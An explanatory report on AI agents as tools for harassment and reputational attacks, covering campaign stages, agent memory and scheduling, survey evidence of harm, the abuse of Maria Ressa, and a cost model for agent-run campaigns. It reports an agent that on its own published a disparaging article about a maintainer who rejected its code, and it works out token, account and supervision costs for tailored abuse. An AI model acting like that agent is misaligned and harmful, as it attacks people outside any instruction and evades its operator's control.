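# AI agents as tools for targeted harassment and reputational attacks

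## Harassment campaigns, reputational attacks and AI agents

A harassment campaign is a sustained series of hostile acts against one person, by one account or many. A reputational attack is an attempt to lower other people's opinion of someone through statements that can be false, misleading or true. People did both long before the internet, have used simple bots for some of the work for years, and can now use AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a code-hosting account, and it takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. It can look someone up, write about them, publish the text and return to the subject the next day.

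An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. The model provider is the company that trains the underlying model or serves it to operators. A platform is any service where accounts can post, send messages or file reports, such as a social network or a code-hosting site.

*SoK*, a 2021 review of more than 150 research papers and news stories by Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, defines online hate and harassment by the attacker's intent to hurt the target emotionally or control them by coercion. Fraudsters, by contrast, want money and need many victims. Defenders can disrupt the payments to fraudsters, but harassers usually have no such income to cut off. People who create disinformation try to change as many minds as possible, while a harasser targets a particular person or group.

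### Two routes to harm

Thomas and colleagues ask, among other questions, whether an attacker intends the target to see the attack and whether the attacker intends an audience to see it. An attack can do harm through the target or through an audience, and these two routes depend on different things.

One form of attack puts pressure on the target through abusive messages, threats, floods of notifications or false reports. It can work even if only the target sees it. *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising* (Hsu, 2025) reports that the internet activist Caitlin Roper found online a picture of herself hanging dead from a noose and another of herself on fire, screaming. The pictures traumatised her even though she obviously knew they were fabricated. The volume of messages can also do damage, whatever their content. Thomas and colleagues call attacks "overloading"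 when they leave someone with hundreds of comments or notifications to sort through.

False reports fit slightly awkwardly here because they need a reader other than the target. But one is enough, such as a moderator, a police dispatcher or an automated system that reacts to complaints, and the wider public does not have to believe the report or even notice it. Thomas and colleagues cite a far-right group in Israel that abused Facebook's reporting tools to get a rival's account suspended and to report pictures of his children.

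The other route is to make statements about the target to other people. *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026) lists "denigration" as a type of harassment, which means sending harmful or cruel statements about a person to others online. This route includes posts, articles, reviews and fake profiles in the target's name. They damage a reputation only if someone finds and believes them, and attackers cannot take either for granted. Some attackers therefore try to make the material easier to find. The Women's Media Center's *Online Abuse 101* describes "Google bombing", in which harassers optimise malicious pages to appear when people search for the target.

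Others publish material and hope it finds an audience. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, called this "post and pray" and contrasted it with efforts to put material in front of a chosen audience. Their main example is Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network that used large numbers of accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. Its posts typically drew no engagement from anyone outside the operation. The number of posts is therefore a poor measure of the damage done by statements made to other people, but a better measure of the pressure on the target, who may have to read them.

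Many real attacks use both routes. Doxxing, the publication of someone's private details to expose them to harm, gives an audience information that its members can use to reach the target. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of more than 4,500 doxxing incidents, 90% of which exposed a postal address. They also describe a former partner who set up dating profiles in the target's name to deceive strangers into turning up at the target's home and workplace, which frightened the target.

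### The stages of a campaign

Nimmo and Hutchins drew on the work of Meta's threat intelligence teams to divide online operations, including harassment, into ten phases. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-enabled influence campaigns, also uses ten phases but divides them differently. Six broader stages are enough to describe a campaign against one person: choosing and researching the target, producing content, getting accounts, posting, reacting to replies, and persisting.

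Research means collecting public or nearly public information about the target, such as their employer, relatives, old posts and accounts under other names. If the target writes under a pseudonym, it may include deanonymisation, which means identifying the person behind the account. The attacker then writes or fabricates material and needs accounts to send it from. Nimmo and Hutchins put accounts before research because anyone who studies people on social media has probably already had to acquire an account. They also stress that their phases are modular. An angry neighbour with one real account, for example, can skip most of them.

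Campaigns usually continue after the initial posts, as the target answers, friends join in, moderators remove content, and the attacker decides what to do next. In *IO Factory*, a campaign that has not met its goal can return from its adaptation phase to an earlier one, up to a set number of times. To persist, a campaign also has to survive removal. When Twitter took down one Spamouflage persona, the operation acquired existing accounts, gave them the same name and picture, and announced, "This is my new account."

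The target's own defences work worst against this last stage. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Platforms Are Fighting Online Abuse* (2023), the researcher Rumman Chowdhury and a co-author argued that blocking and muting suit episodic attacks but do little against groups that keep up a continuous stream from different accounts. People whose jobs depend on being reachable online also cannot easily stop accepting messages.

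Harassment campaigns have taken labour. V_V, an anti-vaccine harassment movement in France and Italy that Meta removed in late 2021, used Telegram channels to coordinate and train its members. It used genuine, duplicate and fake accounts. Much of the members' work was reading and writing, which language models do well. But acquiring accounts may require phone numbers, email addresses and internet connections, which a model cannot create by generating text. Any labour saved by automation will therefore probably vary between stages of a campaign.

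### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A person has to act on a chatbot's answer before it can hurt anyone else, whereas an agent can carry out a harmful task itself. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests misuse by giving models harmful tasks instead of harmful questions. Each task requires two to eight tools, and harassment is one of the test's eleven categories.

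OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns a language model into an agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 and renamed it OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, as it was becoming popular. It runs on the operator's computer, connects to a model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's, and takes instructions through messaging services such as Signal and Telegram.

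The most visible difference between an OpenClaw agent and a chatbot is the agent's tools. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), the agent can browse the web, call other online services, handle files and run scripts, so an instruction in ordinary language can lead to an action on the machine. The user doesn't have to copy text from a chat window into a website.

The agent also keeps information after a conversation ends. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists session histories, daily notes and a file named MEMORY.md among the places where the agent stores it. Notes about a person can therefore still shape what the agent writes days later.

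Scheduled action matters most for persistence. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of the program's code from March 2026, describes a "heartbeat" that ran the agent every 30 minutes by default, whether or not anyone had sent it a message. The developers have since turned the heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Automation*, covers recurring jobs, triggers such as an incoming email, and "standing orders", which give the agent permanent authority for a defined programme of work and load into every session.

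An operator sets the agent's character and limits in a plain-text file called SOUL.md. The program passes this text to the model with every call, and the model interprets it. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* calls this a soft constraint, because no separate check stops an action that the file forbids.

Memory and scheduling together can also produce behaviour that the operator never asked for. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports controlled experiments on a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. During background runs, the agent read misinformation on a simulated social platform and stored it, and the misinformation later influenced its actions in other sessions. The posts contained no hidden commands. The experiments did not involve live platforms or real users, and the developers later changed how the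 program stores some background activity. The results still suggest how an agent could store a false claim about someone without its operator knowing.

### Three degrees of autonomy

The phrase "AI harassment" covers situations that differ greatly in how much a person does. At the lowest degree of autonomy, a person uses a model to write messages or make pictures, then sends them by hand. This takes less work per message but still requires a person for each one.

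A person may instead order an agent to carry out the attack. The person still decides to cause harm, but the agent can continue researching, writing and posting after the person logs off.

At the highest degree, an agent attacks without anyone telling it to. Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes the best-known example. In February 2026, an agent published an article disparaging him after he rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used plotting library he helps maintain.

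It is hard to tell from outside whether an operator ordered an attack or the agent began it unprompted. An operator can give an agent a combative character and a broad goal, leave it running for a week, and truthfully say that they never told it to attack anyone. Another operator could order an attack and blame the software. To distinguish these cases, an investigator would want the agent's instructions and logs, which are usually stored on the operator's own machine.

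An agent's degree of autonomy affects which defences can work. A model may refuse a request because of its training or its provider's rules, but refusal works most directly against a malicious request, and an unprompted attack may not involve one. A platform that looks for automated behaviour has little to detect if a person posts by hand, even when a model wrote every word.

### Who attacks

State units are the best-resourced attackers. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) notes that trolling and doxxing target political opponents, activists and journalists, and also ordinary people when the aim is to make a whole environment toxic. State-sponsored trolls usually coordinate, while others may act alone. Governments and private clients can also hire firms. Nimmo and Hutchins mention seven surveillance-for-hire providers that Meta disrupted in 2021. Their targets included journalists, dissidents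 and the families of opposition figures. These attackers already pay for labour, so an agent would mainly save them wages.

Stalkers and former partners have few resources beyond their own spare time, but they have a strong motive and often private knowledge of the target. *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2025) lists cyberstalking, coercive control and reputation attacks that cause economic harm as forms of technology-facilitated abuse. If a lone stalker is limited by time, software that works through the night could matter more to them than to a state.

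Online crowds attack people without being paid. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), a study of harassed researchers, applies the researcher Alice Marwick's account of how crowds form, in which someone with a following accuses a person of a moral wrong and the followers attack. In the study, the accusers tended to be journalists, politicians or political commentators. Some but not all of the attacks were coordinated, and the accuser's outrage was not always genuine. Such a crowd can form without an AI agent, but an agent might supply the accusation that starts one, or imitate a crowd. A group of agents that have lasting identities, coordinate and adapt is called a swarm.

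Careless operators are a new source of such attacks. They don't intend to hurt anyone, but they set up an agent, give it accounts and a personality, and check on it only occasionally. Shambaugh argued that nobody can shut such agents down centrally, because they run on free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. This is slightly overstated for agents that depend on a commercial model, because the provider can close the operator's account. It is much more accurate for agents that use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's supervision.

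### Cost, frequency and harm

The basic worry, according to the Cyberbullying Research Center, is that each attack used to take time, creativity and effort, and automation removes that limit. This hypothesis is plausible, but it contains several claims that need separate evidence.

The narrowest claim is that agents reduce the time and money a harassment campaign takes. To show this, a researcher would compare the hours and money needed for the same task with and without an agent, at similar quality. Generating text is only one stage of a campaign, so the comparison would also have to include failed runs, the time spent checking the output, and the price of replacing accounts that platforms remove.

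It is unclear whether there are more campaigns. In for-profit crime, cheaper attacks tend to mean more attacks because criminals seek returns. Thomas and colleagues observe that harassers act out of ideology, disaffection or a wish for control, and nobody knows how many people now hold back only because harassment is tedious. Finding out would require consistent counts over time, which seem to be missing. In November 2026, Matias (2026) was still asking publicly whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias expects both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

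Measuring harm means finding out whether targets became afraid, left a platform or lost work, and whether readers believed what they read. Harm can rise or fall independently of the other two. A thousand articles that nobody opens do little damage to a reputation, but harm could grow without more campaigns if each one lasted longer or drew on better research.

Public discussion often conflates the claim that AI agents can carry out such attacks with claims about how easy, common or harmful the attacks are. A later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* concluded from the matplotlib incident that personalised harassment and defamation is "now cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". One incident can show that such an attack is possible, and perhaps that it took its operator little effort, but not how often such attacks happen or how much harm they usually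 do.

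## What studies of harassment show about sustained pressure

Most research on the effects of online harassment concerns attacks by people, and much of it predates AI agents. Researchers usually ask targets what happened or collect and analyse hostile posts. Targets can describe fear, illness and the things they decided not to write, none of which appears in a collection of posts. With the posts, researchers can see what attackers wrote and when, and can count the accounts involved, which someone under attack cannot easily do.

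### Women whose work is public

UN Women commissioned a global survey in late 2025 of women in human rights work, activism and journalism. In *Tipping point*, Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 641 women in 119 countries. Of these women, 70% had experienced online violence in the course of their work, and 41% had experienced offline attacks, abuse or harassment that they linked to online violence. 24% said that some of the online violence had involved AI.

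These categories are broad. "Online violence" covers threats, doxxing, faked images, surveillance and gendered disinformation as well as abusive messages. The offline category ranges from verbal harassment to stalking, physical assault and swatting (making a false emergency call that sends police to someone's home), so the 41% is not limited to women who were physically attacked.

The researchers used purposive sampling, seeking out people in the relevant fields instead of drawing names at random, and snowball sampling, in which contacts pass a survey on to others. To keep out fake responses, UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) and their partners distributed the survey through networks they trusted. Those networks include groups that work on journalists' safety, so they may reach an unusually high number of women who have already been harassed. Of the 1,588 people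 who answered the first question, only 874 finished, and people with nothing to report may have been more likely to drop out. Posetti and colleagues state that the results are not generalisable, so the 70% figure describes only the women who answered.

Several news reports gave the number of respondents as more than 6,000, apparently because of a misread footnote mark. The text has "over 640" followed by a superscript 3, which becomes "6403" when copied.

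In a 2025 survey of women journalists and media workers, 42% linked offline harm to online violence, up from 20% in a similar survey in 2020. The share who had experienced online violence barely changed, from 73% to 75%. If the rise in offline harm is real, online violence led to offline harm more often in 2025, though it was not much more common.

That rise calls for caution. The researchers' significance test assumes random samples, and neither survey had one. They also invited people from the 2020 survey who had agreed to take part in further research, and the worst affected may have been the most likely to agree. The question set no time limit, so a journalist who answered in both years had five more years in which something could happen to her, even if the yearly risk stayed the same.

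The AI figure is even less reliable. The researchers asked whether any of the violence had involved AI "to the best of your knowledge", and 558 women answered. A woman who finds a video of herself doing something she never did has good reason to suspect AI. But an insult written by a language model looks like any other insult, so she probably wouldn't count it. She might also wrongly blame AI for a picture that someone edited by hand.

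Faked images may not make up most of the 24%. In *Tipping point*, the survey's second report (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), only 6% of the women reported deepfakes or manipulated images or video. Even if AI produced all of these, the women who reported them would be less than a third of those who reported AI-assisted abuse. Some women may have recorded fake nude pictures as personal images shared without consent, a category that 12% reported. For the rest, the published results do not show what the AI did, and they do not separate a picture that someone made with an app from a campaign that an agent carried out.

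### How common severe harassment is

Surveys of the general public avoid some of these problems. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, runs a nationally representative one. In its *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), 22% of American adults reported severe harassment on social media in the previous 12 months, up from 18% a year earlier. ADL counts physical threats, sustained harassment, stalking, sexual harassment, doxxing and swatting as severe.

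The polling company YouGov questioned 2,479 adults for the survey, which had a margin of error of two percentage points, according to The Jerusalem Post (2024). That margin covers only chance in the choice of respondents, and some changes in ADL's results over time are hard to explain by chance or real events. ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment 2023* (2023) put the share of adults who had ever experienced online harassment at 52%, up from 40% in 2022. A lifetime figure rises mainly when people are harassed for the first time, so this increase would mean that about one adult in eight was first harassed within a year. That is possible, but a change in who answered, or in how they understood the questions, probably explains some of the increase.

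Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed about 10,000 adults in September 2020 for *The State of Online Harassment* (2021). Roughly four in ten had experienced online harassment, about the same share as in 2017. According to IT-Online, however, the share who had experienced severe harassment rose from 15% in an earlier survey to 18% in 2017 and 25% in 2020. This growth took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a further rise since then would not by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.

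The Pew and ADL figures can't be read as one trend. Pew's severe category leaves out doxxing and swatting, and its 25% is a lifetime figure. ADL's lifetime figure for severe harassment in 2024 was 41%.

A newer survey, Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026), covers only women. Of the 10,000 American women surveyed, 27% reported online abuse, compared with nearly one in four a year earlier. Incogni sells a service that removes people's personal data from the internet, so it benefits from public worry about abuse. It ran the survey online in January 2026 and used quotas to match the population by age, ethnicity and place of residence, but using quotas doesn't ensure honest answers. Pew's research on online polls with volunteer participants found no single reliable way to remove fake respondents (Atske, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*).

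Incogni's 27% is also only about half of ADL's 56% for all adults who have ever been harassed. Women are unlikely to be harassed so much less than men, so most of the gap must come from differences in the surveys' questions and samples. Severe harassment was clearly common in the United States before agents existed, but the measurements are too rough to detect any increase from agents unless it were very large.

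### Illness, silence and the police

In the second UN Women report, 24% of the women said that a professional had diagnosed or treated them for anxiety or depression connected with online violence, and 13% said the same of post-traumatic stress disorder. The rates were highest among writers and other public communicators, including influencers, at 39% and 22%.

The survey asked about diagnosis or treatment, which is a stricter measure than distress and leaves out anyone who never saw a doctor. But respondents judged for themselves whether the diagnosis or treatment was linked to online violence. Many human rights workers and journalists also face arrest, violence and insecure pay, and the survey had no comparison group of women who did the same work without online abuse.

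Many of the women also censored themselves to avoid abuse, 41% on social media and 19% at work. Among women journalists, the social media figure was 45%, up from 30% in 2020, though the same doubts apply to comparing the two samples. One journalist and community organiser, who was living on rice porridge, wrote that she could not cope with "the relentless pressure" and resigned in December 2023. An environmental journalist in India wrote that right-wing groups called her a traitor online, that thousands of WhatsApp messages spread the false allegations, and that local political activists then confronted her relatives. She and others had begun to withdraw from investigative reporting.

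The survey probably misses some of the people whom harassment silenced most completely, because a woman who has left journalism and its professional networks is less likely to receive a questionnaire sent through those networks.

People can also stop themselves from posting before anyone attacks them. In a 2025 survey reported by the American Jewish Committee, 50% of American Jewish women and 30% of Jewish men said that in the past year they had avoided posts that would identify them as Jewish or reveal their views on Jewish issues. The question did not require them to have been targets. A campaign against one visible person could therefore affect other people whom a study of that person would miss.

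People may also stop posting for reasons other than harassment. In a Pew survey of 9,750 adults, those who had left an online community most often said they had lost interest (Gottfried, 2026, *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*). Some do leave because they or others were harassed, as *LGBTQ Americans Stand Out for Being Part of Online Communities* (Sidoti, 2026) notes among LGBTQ adults. Researchers who count abandoned accounts need to ask people why they left to know whether harassment was the reason.

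In the UN Women survey, a quarter of the women had reported online violence to the police. Only 10% of those, or roughly one in forty of all the women surveyed, said that the authorities had successfully brought charges. Of the women who went to the police, 27% met reluctance or refusal to investigate. About 24% were made responsible for their own protection in ways that gave their attackers what they wanted, such as leaving social media, taking a less visible role at work or avoiding controversial subjects in public.

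### The attacks on Maria Ressa

Maria Ressa, who co-founded and runs the Philippine news site Rappler, came under heavy attack online after Rodrigo Duterte became president in 2016. ICFJ's *Maria Ressa* (2021) examined about 400,000 tweets directed at her between December 2019 and February 2021, and about 57,000 Facebook posts and comments from 2016 to 2021. Computer scientists at the University of Sheffield used software to find abusive messages and sort them by theme.

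Almost 60% of the messages that the researchers classed as abuse attacked her credibility, typically by calling her a liar or the "Queen of Fake News". Just over 40% were personal attacks on her appearance, sex, skin colour or sexuality. Many other messages to or about her were not abusive.

The overall figure hides a difference between places. The researchers looked more closely at three sets of highly explicit abuse:

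| Where attackers posted | Messages | Credibility | Personal | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on Ressa's own Facebook page | 263 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Posts elsewhere on Facebook | 1,387 | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Twitter | 1,128 | 56% | 44% | no separate category |

On her own page, where she was sure to see the comments, half of the abuse was personal. Elsewhere on Facebook, where people were mostly talking about her to others, 70% of the abuse attacked her credibility. This fits the distinction between putting pressure on a target and damaging her reputation with an audience. However, the first set of comments is small, and the two sets come from different periods.

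All of these counts are too low. The software worked mainly on English, or on English mixed with Tagalog, and the computer scientists' earlier studies suggest that it catches only about half of abusive English messages. It had no access to private messages on Facebook Messenger, which Ressa said were the most brutal. Images were also a problem. In February 2021 someone sent her a death threat on Twitter whose meaning depended on text inside an image, and the threat was still online two weeks after one of the researchers reported it.

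The abuse of Maria Ressa lasted for years but came in surges. The largest on her Facebook page followed Rappler's investigation of state-linked disinformation in October 2016, when she recorded more than 90 hate messages an hour. The largest on Twitter came in May 2020, after she misspoke in an interview with an Australian broadcaster. Other surges followed her criticism of the government's handling of the pandemic and her conviction for cyberlibel, or online defamation.

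Attackers who work like this have to follow the target's public life and react quickly when something happens. Human attackers must either pay constant attention or rely on organisers to tell them when to act. An agent with scheduled jobs could monitor the target without a person having to keep watch.

### What the campaign did to Ressa

Attacks on Ressa's Facebook page fell only when she began posting less in the second half of 2018. She stopped posting there in 2019. By then, the comments ICFJ examined from the page contained about 14 attacks for every message of support.

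The campaign did not silence Ressa elsewhere. She continued to run Rappler, gave interviews about the attacks and felt "significantly safer" on Twitter. She won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, and the following year she was still writing publicly about the attacks, in *Global Study Is a Vital 'Call to Action' on Online Violence* (Ressa, 2022). A survey that covered only self-censorship on social media would miss much of this. She had a newsroom, well-known lawyers and international support, which most targets lack.

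Some of the offline harm is easy to connect to the posts. People published Maria Ressa's email and office addresses, and in February 2019 Duterte supporters went to Rappler's newsroom with signs that repeated hashtags and accusations from the online campaign. The newsroom doubled its security in response to the threats.

The link with her prosecution is less certain. ICFJ argues that the online attacks created the conditions for it, based partly on bloggers' calls for her arrest two years before it happened. Her lawyer Caoilfhionn Gallagher noted that a spike in abuse coincided with a prosecutor's decision on a third charge. But Duterte publicly attacked Ressa and Rappler, his statements encouraged the online abuse, and his government brought the cases. The government's hostility could have led to both the abuse and the prosecution, even if the abuse made the prosecution easier to defend.

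### Who sent the abuse

The most abusive tweets were spread across many accounts. In one part of its analysis, ICFJ counted 1,218 highly explicit tweets from 878 accounts, or about 1.4 each. The busiest account sent 13. Some of these accounts also sent subtler abuse that the software missed, so their real output was higher.

The accounts that abused Ressa were newer than the others that tweeted at or about her, but most were hardly throwaway accounts. Those still online were almost five years old on average, compared with more than six and a half for the whole dataset. They had fewer followers and tweeted about four times a day, compared with almost 13. By February 2021, Twitter had suspended 6% of the abusive accounts and 3% of all accounts in the dataset. A moderator who looked at one account at a time would often have seen only one or two offensive tweets.

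The data company Graphika found clearer signs of organisation around the verdict in June 2020. Over nine days, more than 40 pro-Duterte accounts mentioned Ressa over 30 times each, and mostly retweeted messages from a few sources. Accounts created since April 2020 made up 18% of the pro-Duterte group but produced 27% of its activity. Graphika treated the combination of new accounts, few followers and high activity as a possible sign that someone had created accounts in bulk.

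Rappler's 2016 investigation had found a much smaller core of 26 fake Facebook accounts, run by three people, that influenced nearly three million others, according to The Conversation. The three planted messages in groups to provoke the members. The Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders* reports that the wider propaganda operation could "command and influence" about 52,000 accounts by November 2016. These figures don't measure how many accounts abused Ressa, and "influence" could mean little more than that a message appeared in a group.

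The campaign seems to have combined a few organisers, some fake accounts and a large number of real supporters. Replacing three organisers with an agent would save three people's time, which matters little to a government. Using an agent to imitate hundreds of people who each write one or two messages would save more writing, but the attacker would also need hundreds of accounts that look several years old.

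### Volume, repetition and personal detail

AI could increase the number of messages, prolong a campaign or add more private information to it. Surveys and collections of posts mostly record these together, so it is hard to tell which hurts people most. Ressa, for example, experienced all three at once. The UN Women reports do not relate illness or self-censorship to how many messages a woman received or how long they continued.

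Pew and ADL both classify sustained harassment as severe. This is a reasonable way to sort survey answers, but it does not measure how much worse six months of harassment is than a weekend of it. The journalist who resigned blamed relentless pressure, which makes it plausible that duration matters but does not show how much.

An experiment provides somewhat better evidence on personal detail. CU Boulder Today's *Fear of political doxing may push some Americans out of public life* (2026) describes a study by Jason Thatcher, Annika Stäcker and Julia Hett, published in *MIS Quarterly* in March 2026. The researchers asked 300 Americans to imagine being nominated for their local school board. They then showed each participant a simulated doxxing attack that used the participant's real views on abortion and personal details they had volunteered, such as their hometown.

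After seeing the attack, people were less willing to run for office, join public debate or take on community leadership. Fear was a more common reaction than anger, and frightened participants were less likely to say they would continue. Anger sometimes kept people involved. People with less firmly held views had stronger emotional reactions than those with strong convictions, contrary to the researchers' expectations, and were more likely to withdraw.

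This result matters for campaigns against people who are not professional activists. Ressa responded to threats by investigating the people behind them. Someone who is only thinking about joining a school board has less reason to tolerate abuse, and a single well-researched message might deter them.

The experiment has two important limits. Participants said what they thought they would do about an imaginary nomination, and nobody published their information or threatened them. The researchers also personalised every attack, so they could show that people found the attacks frightening but could not separate the effect of the personal details from that of the hostility. To do so, they would have needed to give some participants an equally hostile attack with no personal details. They could also have begun to measure the effect of repetition by sending another group the same attack several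 times over a few weeks.

### Whether a person or a program sent the messages

Targets and researchers who collect posts see a message and an account name. They usually cannot tell whether a person typed the message, copied it from a chatbot, or had an agent write and send it.

Signs of coordination do not prove that harassment is automated. After Ressa's 2016 investigation of fake accounts, pro-Duterte bloggers encouraged their followers to flood her with comments to prove that they were "not trolls". She received a mass of similar messages in a short time, many of them probably from real people. Newly created accounts are also ambiguous evidence. When Ressa came under attack in December 2021 over a story about Ferdinand Marcos Jr., Rappler traced the abuse to new Twitter accounts in a network that also made the hashtag #LabanMarcos trend. This suggests coordination, but a person can open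 accounts by hand.

To identify the sender, an investigator needs records from platforms and model providers, such as login data or a user's requests to a model. Even those records would not show how much of the harm AI had added, because a person might have carried out the same attack without it.

ICFJ's data on Ressa end in February 2021, well before ChatGPT, so they show that people with a president's encouragement and a large following could keep up a campaign for years without today's models. The 2020 survey of women journalists and the 2025 UN Women survey fall on either side of ChatGPT's release, but other things also changed between them. ADL mentions layoffs in platforms' enforcement teams and Twitter's decision to relax its hate speech policy and restore banned accounts. Posetti and colleagues also point to rising authoritarianism and greater awareness of the problem, which could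 make women more likely to report abuse.

Researchers could narrow the gap by asking respondents when each attack happened and why they believed it involved AI. They would learn more by comparing attacks known to be automated with similar manual ones and following the targets of both. Neither the surveys nor the Ressa study makes this comparison.

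## How agents change the cost of a campaign

The studies of harassment record what it does to targets and say little about what it costs attackers. Attackers pay for some parts of a campaign once and for others again with each new target. One way to write the total cost is:

*C = F + N × (R + W + A + S + q × P)*

F is the fixed cost of setting up, such as learning the software and writing its instructions, and N is the number of targets. Each target adds costs for research (R), writing (W), accounts and posting (A), and supervision (S), which means checking the work and fixing problems. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the probability of getting caught (q) multiplied by the cost of getting caught (P). Costs include the attacker's time, even when it is unpaid.

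An AI agent mainly reduces the labor of research and writing, because both are largely text work. It can also post without help, though someone still has to supervise it. It does much less to lower the price of an established account with real followers, and it cannot make an audience pay attention or a court show leniency.

### A month of messages

An attacker who wants to send one person 200 tailored messages a day, and takes three minutes to write and post each one, would need 10 hours a day. Over 30 days, that is 300 hours for 6,000 messages.

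Wage figures for this kind of work are hard to find. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) lists wages reported for Russian operations between 2014 and 2022, which range from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. At those rates, the 300 hours cost between $423 and $2,859, or $1,641 at the midpoint of $5.47. The workload is also realistic, since one of the operations, Cyber Front Z, expected its staff to write 200 comments per shift.

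Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If an agent reads 5,000 tokens before each message (its instructions, notes on the target and the target's latest posts) and writes 500, including its own reasoning, each message costs six cents, and a month of 6,000 messages costs $360. This assumes that the model does not refuse the requests.

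For the other terms, the estimate assumes that both attackers buy 200 new accounts at 10 cents each, replace half of them during the month, and are never caught. The person working by hand spends 10 hours on research. The agent reads a million tokens and writes 50,000 to do its research, which costs about $10, while its operator spends 10 hours on set-up and half an hour a day on supervision. With all time valued at $5.47 an hour, the campaign costs $1,726 by hand and $537 with an agent. The working time falls much further, from 310 hours to 25.

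The table below changes one assumption at a time. The cheaper model in it is Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to Oz in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*.

| What changes | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,726 | $537 |
| Lowest wage ($1.41 an hour) | $467 | $435 |
| Highest wage ($9.53 an hour) | $2,984 | $638 |
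| Cheaper model | $1,726 | $213 |
| Operator checks every message, in half the time it takes to write one | $1,726 | $1,275 |
| Ten calls to the model for each message | $1,726 | $7,617 |
| Established X accounts at $17 each | $6,796 | $5,607 |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $6 million fine | $7,726 | $6,537 |

An organisation that pays its writers the lowest wage would save almost nothing by using an agent that runs on a frontier model. It would have to use a cheaper model to benefit much.

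The most expensive agent in the table might search for news about the target, open a few pages and check its notes before it writes each message. Each step requires another call to the model, and every call sends the whole conversation again, as Oz, a software engineer at Upstash, points out. In the table's example, the conversation grows from 5,000 tokens to 23,000 over ten calls, and the month's messages cost $7,440. Providers charge much less for text the model has recently processed, though Anthropic's September 2026 rate card adds a 25% surcharge for storing it. With both applied, the messages would cost about $2,200, which is still more than the person's wages at the midpoint. An attacker who doesn't need the best model could use Haiku 4.5, which would make the same calls for $930 without any discount.

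### How much checking the messages need

Musser assumes that in most campaigns people would review a model's posts before publishing them. This saves money over writing posts by hand roughly when α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster someone can review a post than write one, and p is the share of the model's posts that are usable. If people review four times as fast as they write, for example, more than one in four of the model's posts must be usable. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a person reads five posts in the time it takes to write one and more than 20% of the model's output is usable.

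Nobody had measured how much faster propagandists can review a model's posts than write their own, so Musser assumed reviewing was 2 to 10 times faster, based on studies of programmers who used AI suggestions. Across that range, a model would save money on average once 25% of its posts were usable. A highly reliable model would cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

These estimates are for propaganda, where a clumsy post can expose an account as fake or fail to persuade anyone. An abusive message sent straight to its target can frighten or exhaust them even if it is badly written, so a harasser could accept a lower standard and skip most of the checking. Musser makes the related point that full automation may already have been good enough in 2023 for campaigns meant only to distract people.

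Supervision also limits how many people one attacker can target at once. Someone who spends 10 hours a day writing 200 messages by hand has no time for a second target. With an agent that needs half an hour of supervision per target each day, the attacker could target 20 people in the same 10 hours, for about $8,000 a month in models and accounts.

### What attackers could already buy

Hostile comments were cheap to buy in bulk before agents. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports an experiment between September and November 2025 in which the researchers paid commercial providers €121 and received 17,442 fake comments on their own advertisements. At that rate, 6,000 comments would cost about €42, far less than either campaign in the worked example.

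The saving from an agent therefore depends on what the attacker would otherwise have done. An agent is usually cheaper than a person who studies the target and writes each message. It costs more than a package of fake comments, but it can refer to the target's employer, sister or post from that morning. Agents lower the cost of tailored abuse much more than the cost of abuse in bulk. How much this matters depends on whether personal detail makes abuse more harmful, and the school board experiment by Thatcher, Stäcker and Hett could not isolate that effect.

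### Accounts and followers

New accounts are also cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index of what vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message. The worldwide average was 10 cents for X and Instagram. It was higher for apps where an attacker can message someone directly, at 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Prices also varied by country, averaging $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive, and 26 cents in the United States.

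When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big provider's verifications worked only 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, each working account costs almost five times the listed price.

Attackers can spread part of this cost over several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) models one SIM card that verifies five accounts. At the older prices it uses, a card costs between 14 and 42 cents, or about 3 to 8 cents per account, while a single-use code costs 14 cents. But a shared number connects the accounts, so a platform that finds one may find them all.

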